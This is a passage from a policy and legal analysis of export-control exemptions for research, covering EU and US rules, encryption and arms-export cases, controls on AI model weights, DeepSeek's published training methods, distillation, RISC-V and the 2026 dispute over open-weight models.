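Fouchier's team had no military purpose, and the dispute was about what others might do with its results. Some European research now has both civilian and military purposes from the start. SIPRI argued in 2026 that this "dual-use by design" research strains the basic research exemption.

Guidance treats readiness levels 1 and 2 as a sign that research has no particular application yet. This sign is unreliable for dual-use by design projects, because researchers may have identified a military application before the first experiment, when the project is still at level 1. SIPRI wants governments to clarify when the exemption applies to such projects, if necessary in new guidance.

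More of these projects are coming. An EU regulation of December 2025 opened the European Innovation Council's Accelerator to military and dual-use start-ups, including university spin-offs. The Accelerator funds companies that are close to bringing a new technology to market. An expert report, *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, goes further and recommends dual-use by design for the EU's next research programme, under the principle "as open as possible, as secure as necessary".

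Germany is also reconsidering its civil clauses, in which most of its universities commit to research for peaceful purposes. In March 2026 a court in Bavaria ruled that the state could not force universities to work with the military but could prohibit the clauses.

The existing legal definition can handle some of this, because it excludes work "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim", and a military aim is as practical as a civilian one. A level 1 project to find materials that hide a particular drone from radar would be unlikely to qualify. A project that studies how a class of materials absorbs radio waves, with a paragraph on possible uses in both stealth and mobile phones, would probably still qualify. The hard cases lie between these, where a funding agency has asked for military relevance and the researchers have described it only in general terms.

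The effect on licences may also be smaller than SIPRI suggests, because losing the exemption matters only if the research contains listed technology. Early work on chips, batteries or sensors seldom explains how to reach a threshold, so most of it will stay uncontrolled whatever its purpose. The exemption matters most where an entry has no threshold, as with pathogens, or where the link to listed goods is looser, as with nuclear technology, so a narrower reading would affect those fields first.

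Universities have several reasons to want the exemption kept broad. Fouchier estimated that under the 2013 judgment, hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need a licence. Officials would have to read them all, and nearly all would describe ordinary medical research. Delays would also hinder other laboratories, which use published mutations to watch for dangerous strains and test vaccines. Enemark also reports warnings that ambitious scientists would leave a field in which they might not be able to publish.

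Another argument is that basic and applied research don't follow a fixed order. A practical problem can lead to a basic question, and the answer can suggest a new device. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, where researchers think about applications from the start. Under a strict reading of the definition, thinking about applications could be enough to disqualify a biologist from the exemption.

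Scientists' careers depend on publishing quickly, which is the usual objection to letting them judge their own case. The objection is fair, but it does not mean that an export office should judge instead. In advice published after the H5N1 dispute, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) favoured a standing advisory committee with both scientific and security expertise. Researchers could have consulted it from the funding stage onwards, before they had a finished manuscript. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise.

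Enemark pointed out that a scientist might describe a project as applied research to win a grant and as basic research to avoid export controls. Dual-use-by-design funding makes this harder, because a team that promised a military use in its successful application has already put in writing the practical aim it would have to deny to call the project basic research.

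## Published and fundamental research in United States law

In 2011 the US biosecurity board could only recommend that *Science* leave details out of a bird flu paper. The work was unclassified and intended for publication, and US dual-use rules usually require no export licence for such information, even before it is published. The rules follow from a 1980s policy, adopted when officials were worried about the Soviet Union reading American research.

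### The Corson report and NSDD-189

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in the magazine Physics Today, traces the dispute to the Bucy report of 1976, in which a Defense Department panel advised the government to worry less about finished products and more about the know-how behind them. Because know-how spreads through papers and conversations, officials began to take an interest in scientists. In August 1982, authors withdrew about a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the department objected. Soviet scientists were due to attend the conference.

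That year a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the problem for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met all of these criteria:

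- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few fields in this grey area, the panel suggested contract terms short of classification, such as giving the sponsor 60 days to request changes to a manuscript.

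President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It provides that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The directive has no middle category between unrestricted and classified research. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the funding agency must classify it, and must consider doing so before awarding the money.

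Classified research is expensive because it requires security clearances and guarded premises, and many universities refuse it on campus. These burdens are part of the appeal of using classification to restrict research, because an agency has to decide that a particular project justifies them. Researchers also know the terms before they start. However, a project may turn out to be sensitive halfway through. The directive therefore tells agencies to review their grants periodically, but the early results may already be in print by then.

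The Physics Today editorial called NSDD-189 a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found a loophole in the directive's last sentence, which forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The export control acts are statutes, so the directive left it to the export regulations to settle whether a paper needs an export licence.

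The directive also does not stop a university from agreeing to restrictions in a contract. *Fundamental Research*, guidance from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reserves restrictions for national security needs and for rare cases in which work is likely to disclose critical details of military systems or their manufacture.

### When information counts as published

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US dual-use rules, exempt most open research through two sections, 15 CFR 734.7 and 734.8. Section 734.7 covers unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. A journal that anyone can buy, a public library, an open conference and a public website all count. This provision is close to the EU's public-domain exemption.

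Section 734.7 also covers some manuscripts before publication. An author who intends to make the work public if a journal or conference accepts it may send it to co-authors, editors and reviewers, in the United States or abroad. The author may also send it to researchers conducting fundamental research and to organisers of open conferences (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). A group in Boston can therefore email a detailed paper on a fast converter chip to a reviewer in São Paulo, but the group in Graz would need a licence to send any passage containing controlled technology.

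The American rule names the permitted recipients, such as people reviewing a paper. A company therefore cannot use it to send a design to a customer who wants to build the chip, even if the company promises to publish the design.

### What the fundamental research exclusion releases

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software from the EAR if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them, even if nobody has written them up yet (Bureau of Industry and Security, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

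This definition does not depend on readiness levels or practical aims. A group's research on a better battery for a carmaker can qualify if the group is free to publish it, although the work would probably not be basic scientific research under Annex I. The US exclusion also covers software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state that research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it.

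The difficult cases usually involve a sponsor who wants to see the paper first.

| Sponsor's condition | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| Short delay to protect a patent | None |
| Check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information | None |
| Power to veto publication of the results | No exclusion until the power expires or the sponsor gives it up |
| Government approval before publication, with a right to refuse | No exclusion until the researchers have met the condition and are free to publish |
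| General reminder that export laws apply | None |

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything used to produce them. Suppose a chip company lends a university a listed machine and supplies a process recipe on condition that nobody discloses it. The students can publish their measurements. But the recipe existed before the project and isn't public, so it remains controlled if it contains listed technology. Otherwise a company could remove the controls on any secret technology by sharing it with a university. The exclusion doesn't apply to the machine either, because neither section covers goods. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that the protection does not automatically extend to equipment, materials or proprietary information they use.

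Researchers can also lose the exclusion by deciding to restrict a result, which then becomes subject to the EAR. This complicates proposals such as Enemark's, in which only selected foreign scientists would see the dangerous details of a virus experiment. In the United States, publishing everything would need no export licence, but withholding the method from publication and emailing it to chosen experts abroad might need one. The rule makes sense for company secrets, but it can make dangerous research legally easier to publish than to share selectively.

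### Encryption code as speech

The EAR did not extend this freedom to encryption. In the early 1990s the government treated most strong encryption software as a weapon, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment.

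The government answered that code, unlike an essay about cryptography, is a tool, because a person with no interest in what Snuffle expressed could use it on a computer to hide messages from American intelligence.

The district court sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement for official permission before speaking. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, but this system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for proper review by a court. The dissenting judge thought the code was mainly functional and that Bernstein could not bring this kind of challenge.

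The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. A court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules against Bernstein's activities. The case therefore did not establish a binding right to publish code, although some popular accounts say it did. The litigation surely helped to change the policy, however.

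Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. The distinction follows from treating the electronic version as a working device, though it looks absurd because anyone can type or scan a printed page.

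Junger lost in the district court. In April 2000 the federal appeal court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court did not strike down the licence requirement. It said the government could regulate code for what it does, provided officials showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. Because the regulations had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they passed this test.

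In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code without prior review if they notified the government. Since 2021 notice has been required only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Compiled programs get the same treatment if their source code is public and meets these conditions. Section 734.7 still has an exception for encryption, but it no longer affects most open-source programmers in practice.

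In a newer exception, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps control over certain files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. This is a narrower form of the government's argument from the encryption cases, since it treats a file that a machine can use directly to make a receiver more as a component than as a description. An article about how a receiver works can stay public.

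Neither encryption case decided whether the government may stop a scientific paper that contains no working code. The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which controls information on nuclear weapons even if a private person works it out from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Officials may be able to block a paper if they can point to a grave and immediate danger, but they would have to justify the order to a court. A general licence requirement for papers in strategic fields would be much harder to defend.

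### *United States v. Roth*

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on ways to steer an aircraft with plasma, an electrically charged gas, instead of moving flaps. In 2004 a university spin-off won an Air Force contract to develop the idea for military drones, with Roth as a subcontractor. Two graduate students assisting him, one Chinese and one Iranian, got access to technical data from the project. In 2006 Roth took project documents on a lecture trip to China after the university's export control officer warned him that the work was controlled.

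In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeal court that had decided Junger's case upheld the convictions in January 2011.

The case came under the arms export rules, not the EAR. Those rules cover military items, including technical data for developing them, and have their own provision for fundamental research. Oklahoma State University tells its researchers that university work loses the protection of that provision if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work under specific controls on access and dissemination. Although Roth worked on a campus with students, his project was not open science, because it was a contract to develop a military product and came with export control terms.

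Roth's lawyers argued that the data concerned an early stage of testing and were not yet about a military aircraft. The court replied that the project's purpose was to develop the technology for a military drone, and that data for development were covered. Roth's lawyers also argued that a conviction required proof that he knew the data were on the munitions list. The court held that it was enough for him to know that sharing them was illegal. That standard still protects a professor who makes an honest mistake about an obscure entry, but not one who had ignored a warning.

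Roth's case raised no speech issue like the one in Bernstein, because Roth was not trying to tell the public anything and the rules did not stop academics from writing about plasma physics in general.

### Deemed exports and a European laboratory

Much of the data in Roth's case never left Tennessee, but the arms rules, like the EAR, also cover releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. The EAR call such a release a deemed export and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to refugees and others with protected status, so it may apply to only one of two colleagues with Chinese passports.

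The limit depends on what counts as a "release." A handout circulated by the university association COGR (2001) gives the old definition, under which a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment was itself a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, an inspection must reveal controlled technology to count, so walking past a closed machine is not a release.

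Operating the machine is usually allowed too. For most dual-use entries, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a student learning to run experiments rarely needs all of them. The risk is in the drawings and confidential recipes that explain how to build the machine or reproduce its performance.

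Controls under EU law depend mainly on where the information goes and much less on the recipient's citizenship. For example, a Chinese citizen on a student visa might be doing a doctorate on advanced chips in either Boston or Graz. In the table, the unpublished information contains listed technology, and nobody has warned the university of a weapons use.

| Transfer | Boston | Graz |
|---|---|---|
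| Student reads unpublished results of an open project on campus | No licence | No licence |
| Student reads a supplier's confidential recipe on campus | Licence normally needed | No licence |
| Student takes the recipe home to Shanghai | Licence normally needed | Licence needed |
| Group emails the open project's unpublished results to Shanghai | No licence if it intends to publish them | Licence needed unless the work is basic research |

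American law is stricter than EU law about sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country, but less strict about unpublished results. The EU's rules on technical assistance hardly change the first difference, because a foreign doctoral student who has moved to Graz may well count as a resident rather than a temporary visitor.

The American approach has a practical advantage because customs officers cannot inspect what a student remembers and takes home. But citizenship is only a rough guide to where knowledge will end up. A Chinese student may spend a whole career in Boston, and an American colleague who is free to read the recipe may later take a job in Shanghai. Sharing the recipe with an employer there would be an ordinary export, but the authorities would have to find out about it before they could act.

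### Attempts to narrow the exclusion in 2025 and 2026

NSDD-189 remained in force in March 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's review, *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* describes a 2023 report from the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that called for reform of the directive because China was acquiring technology through fundamental research.

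*Fox in the Henhouse*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in September 2025, makes the most detailed recent case against openness. The committee found about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. In just over half, those collaborators had links to China's defence research and industry. The committee disagreed with some Pentagon officials who, it said, believe research should stay open if it is "fundamental" and neither classified nor controlled. It argued that the exchange isn't mutual, because China directs its scientists towards military goals and limits foreign access to its own publications.

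The count measures how common such contacts are, but not how much military value passed through them. A paper may acknowledge a Pentagon grant that paid for only one author's share of the work. The committee's case studies are more relevant. In one, research on nitrogen with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory allegedly led to more powerful explosives and helped China's nuclear weapons programme. If that is right, it is a serious objection to the Corson panel's finding that open science leaks little, since no secret had to be stolen. In another, a student at Duke University allegedly passed proprietary work on an "invisibility cloak" to China. This case is a weaker argument against the exclusion, which doesn't cover proprietary work.

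The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain institutions controlled by foreign adversaries. Two associations of research universities objected in a letter to Congress that the bill's definitions would reach study abroad programmes, conferences and papers up to five years old (AAU and APLU, 2025). They also argued that collaboration shows American scientists where China is ahead, and that ending it "foists a blindfold on the United States". They could cite the Pentagon's guidance of August 2025, which found that the benefits of open research greatly outweighed any security gained from controlling it. Scientific publishers warned in a letter that the bill would damage the exchange of knowledge on which progress depends (STM and AAP, 2025).

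Congress left the bill out of the annual defence act it passed in December 2025, AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reported. It also dropped an amendment that, according to Mayer Brown, would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left. The amendment applied to research relating to items under dual-use controls and would have required reports to the Commerce Department about the researchers' later work for designated foreign entities. This would have been closer to export control than a funding ban is, because it would have tracked where researchers took their knowledge.

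The Pentagon adopted several of the committee's ideas anyway. In January 2026 it barred fundamental research funding for companies on its list of Chinese military companies and ordered annual checks of at least a quarter of the awards that had no special security measures. It later ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with listed foreign entities and assess the exposure of export-controlled research by 31 August. By October, universities were cutting foreign ties, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The NSF had meanwhile moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted entities and their employees, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

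These measures attach conditions to funding and leave section 734.8 unchanged. The Constitution restricts such conditions less than it restricts licensing requirements for publication, which may be one reason why the pressure has come through grants. Under these conditions, a professor can lose funding over a collaboration that needs no export licence.

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed to stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaboration with a wide range of countries, including foreign adversaries, unless a statute or a political appointee allowed it. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science argues that the restrictions would disqualify federally funded research from the exclusion, exposing a vast amount of it to export controls (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*).

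Section 734.8 gives this argument some support. It limits fundamental research to work for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons", and a ban on working with adversaries looks like such a restriction. But under a note to the same section, results from government-funded projects that exclude certain categories of people still qualify if the researchers comply with the controls and are free to publish. Research under a grant that forbids a Chinese partner but lets the American team publish everything should therefore still count as fundamental research under the EAR. The arms export rules are stricter, and a cautious university might apply for licences it doesn't need.

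Snyder (2026), writing for the Association of American Universities, asked the office to revise the proposal substantially, publish a new draft and allow at least a year before any final version took effect. China Daily reported that the rule was due to start on 1 October, but that the Senate had passed a temporary spending measure that blocked the government from finalising or enforcing it until 11 December.

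The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) supports federal money for basic and fundamental research that companies have too little reason to fund. It also calls for automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects and a ban on fundamental research funding for "high-risk entities". It promises to keep export controls up to date with new technologies and to remove outdated controls that impede international collaboration.

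## AI model weights, methods and open chip designs

American officials designed the exclusion for published technology with articles and lectures in mind. People can run an open-weight AI model the day they download it, whereas they would still have to build a chip they read about in an article. A model's weights, the parameters it learns in training, may take months of computing on thousands of chips to produce, yet they fit on a portable disk. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes. The United States once put weights on its control list, but the entry left out published weights and officials never enforced it.

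### Entry 4E091

The entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered the weights of AI models whose training took 10²⁶ mathematical operations or more. BIS explained how to count them. For each piece of training data, a simple network performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

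operations = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data. For a language model, these pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words. The next table applies the formula to two open-weight models, using the figures their developers published.

| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
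| DeepSeek's V3 (2024) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

Reaching 10²⁶ operations would keep 32,000 H100s busy for about three months if they ran at 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed.

BIS used training computing power as a stand-in for capability because models tend to improve with more of it and developers decide the amount before training starts. It conceded that better measures might appear. It decided against a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers had their own.

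Exporting weights above the threshold required a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial, because one leaked copy could spread everywhere. The main exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan and Taiwan, store weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. Only ten of the 27 EU states were partners, so a German company could use the exception but an Austrian one could not. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

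The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, since small research groups could test them for safety and small companies could adapt them for uses such as translation. A company's private version of an open model also needed no licence, unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total.

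The controls also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this let the threshold rise as open models improved.

However, the wording did not quite match that purpose. The exclusion depended on how many operations it would take to equal the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If that number were 4 × 10²⁴ and an American company had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse model, the entry would still have covered the worse model. BIS specified that the number would not fall as methods improved, but this made no difference if the number had never risen above 10²⁶.

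BIS also anticipated that companies would train small models on the output of large ones. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train could cross the threshold if it learned mainly from a closed model that had taken 9 × 10²⁵.

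### The repeal and the Anthropic directive

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

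BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Entry 4E091 lasted until 19 November 2026, when the interim rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster lists the entry among the provisions that this rule removed. The licence requirement therefore stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after officials had promised not to enforce it.

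Closed weights are subject to the export regulations even without an entry on the control list, and BIS can require a licence by letter, as it did for Nvidia's H20. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By 1 July the department had allowed Anthropic to restore them (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

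The directive went much further than 4E091 because it treated use of a model as an export even when the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. The directive was effective only because Anthropic could switch the models off. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have done that, and there would have been little for the directive to restrict, since published technology is outside the export regulations.

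### Weights in EU law

The November 2025 text of Annex I had no entry for model weights. Published accounts of the November 2026 update do not mention one, and the national lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland mainly cover equipment such as chips, chipmaking machines and quantum computers.

The chip entries do not cover model weights either. A model, like a training method, is not "required" for the chip it runs on, because an H100 has the same total processing performance (TPP) with or without the model.

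A model trained solely to recover encryption keys is hard to classify. An official could argue that it falls under 5D002, the entry for codebreaking software, but the company that trained it might reply that weights are data, not software, because Annex I defines software as programs. A general chatbot that can also find weaknesses in encryption is easier to classify, because nobody designed it for that purpose.

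The EU does set a computing threshold for models in a different law, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require a licence to export the model.

If Annex I listed model weights, their public-domain status would depend on the terms of their release. In February 2023, Meta released the first Llama model only to researchers it approved. Under the Commission's guidance, this case-by-case approval would have kept the weights out of the public domain. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta lets people pass on later versions but forbids some uses, including military ones. These versions would probably still qualify as public domain, because the legal test concerns restrictions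 on dissemination rather than use.

### Military use of open models

Researchers linked to the Chinese military have used Meta's Llama models despite Meta's ban on military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body. They had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed some other AI models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. A second paper, by researchers at a state aircraft company, described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies.

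These papers show that military researchers wanted to use the model and that a licence term could not stop them. They are weaker evidence that Llama gave China a military advantage. The ChatBIT team used only about 100,000 military dialogues, and nothing in the reporting showed that a unit had adopted the tool. Meta dismissed the importance of a single, old model. Days later, it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

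Later evidence points to Chinese models instead. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. The company said the vehicle could carry out combat support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Because tenders record what an army wants to buy, they are better evidence of demand than an academic paper, but they do not prove that the systems work.

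This shift weakens one argument for restricting American open models. In 2023, a Chinese military laboratory without Llama would have had to use a worse model, but now it can choose a domestic one whose developer is available to help.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek releases detailed reports as well as weights. Its report on V3 explains how to train a large model on H800s, the chips with slowed connections that Nvidia sold in China until late 2023. Several of the techniques deal directly with that weakness:

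- V3 consists of many small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek limited every token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers.
- On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication while the rest kept calculating.
- The program scheduled its work so that data for one batch travelled while the chips calculated with another.
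- Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory and transfer time as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek added up the results at higher precision to keep rounding errors small.

The company also reported how much computing it used. R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, builds on V3. Its figures come from a September 2025 article in *Nature*.

| Training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
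|---|---|---|
| V3, main run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3, longer texts and final adjustments | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

Many news reports gave the V3 total of $5.6 million as the price of the model, although DeepSeek had expressly left out its earlier research and its experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The total assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so it does not show what the company spent on chips, and it excludes salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but the servers also ran other projects and could go on to train many more models. According to the R1 article, the company also used A100s for preparatory experiments.

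The headline cost is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would need. The chip-hours are more informative, because a developer who already has the data and the staff can see from them how much computing a successful run takes.

Export law can do little about such reports. They came from China, so no American or European exporter sent them abroad, and anyone may now share them. DeepSeek had built on published foreign work, including Google's 2017 design for language models and Meta's technique for training models to predict several tokens at once.

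Chip controls still have an effect even when methods are published, because an American developer can use the same methods on fifty times as many chips.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47%.

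In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors, but distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons Chinese models had caught up, while an American official called it the main one.

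Export control lists are poorly suited to this transfer. Answers to mathematics problems are not listed technology, however many there are, and the strong model's weights are never transferred. Even 4E091, which had a rule on generated data, would not have covered the most prominent cases, because the Chinese companies published the resulting weights and the entry exempted published weights regardless of how they were trained. Companies that sell access can limit suspicious accounts, but someone who spreads the questions over thousands of accounts is hard to distinguish from ordinary customers.

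### RISC-V

Open technology also matters in processors. An instruction set is the set of commands that a processor understands, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Intel and AMD control the one used in most PCs, and the British company Arm licenses the one used in most phones. RISC-V, which began at Berkeley in 2010, is an open standard that anyone may use without paying. Its basic version has only 40 instructions. The organisation that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared that trade restrictions might cut off their access to the standard.

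In October 2023 several members of Congress, including the Republicans Michael McCaul and Marco Rubio and the Democrat Mark Warner, urged the government to act against China's use of the RISC-V standard. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, wanted BIS to require a licence before any American person or company worked with Chinese entities on RISC-V. Eighteen lawmakers followed with a letter in November. The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but had to be careful not to harm American companies in international standards groups.

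The lawmakers' concern was reasonable, because a Chinese company that switches from Arm to RISC-V no longer depends on a licence that can be withdrawn. In March 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing guidance to promote RISC-V nationwide, and Alibaba introduced a RISC-V server processor at about the same time.

But the standard is a published document, so the export regulations do not cover it, and chip designers in China already have it. It also contains little of what makes a chip fast. Speed comes from the circuits that carry out the instructions and the factory that makes them, so one processor can be a thousand times faster than another that uses the same 40 instructions. The instruction set is therefore not "required" to reach any TPP threshold. A RISC-V chip with a TPP of 5,000 meets the criteria of 3A090 just as an Nvidia chip does, and the factory that makes it faces the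 same presumption.

Gallagher's proposal would have targeted the help that American engineers give with RISC-V, which can be controlled because engineers can stop attending meetings. The harm would fall mostly on American companies, which would lose influence over a standard they use. Nvidia, for example, puts RISC-V controllers in its graphics chips. Chinese engineers could continue extending the standard without American participation.

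An open design discloses more than an open standard because it describes a processor's circuits as well as its commands. The Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes the full source code of its XiangShan processors, which are ordinary processors far below the AI thresholds. A group in Graz would probably need a licence for the first release of an equally detailed design for a chip with a TPP above 6,000, whereas a group in Boston generally would not.

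### The dispute over open release

The best reason to restrict open weights is that release is irreversible. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that developers cannot recall a published model, and that users can get around its safeguards with further training or crafted prompts. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block the requests or turn the model off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but if the model is open, the company can only publish a warning.

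Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has also raised an economic objection to open weights. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a new version of its open model Kimi, he argued that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. The International Center for Law & Economics, which reports his argument, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. It wants a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Ball is partly right, since a company cannot charge much for what a rival gives away. But the largest American developers kept raising and spending enormous sums while open models improved, so any discouragement has been hard to see so far.

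Much of the 2026 dispute is about models from China. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run both open and closed models.

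Export controls are an odd way to restrict Chinese model weights, because the weights are coming into the United States, not leaving it. Washington could still deny chips to the companies that train the models, or forbid American cloud companies to host them. Khawam argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints, and the weights file is no longer a chokepoint once it is public.

Restricting American open models would be legally simpler but might achieve less. One article in Just Security, another law and policy publication, argues that restrictions would not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models. Another warns that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Both arguments depend on Chinese companies continuing to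 publish models nearly as good as the American ones. If they stopped, an American restriction would keep more AI capability out of reach.

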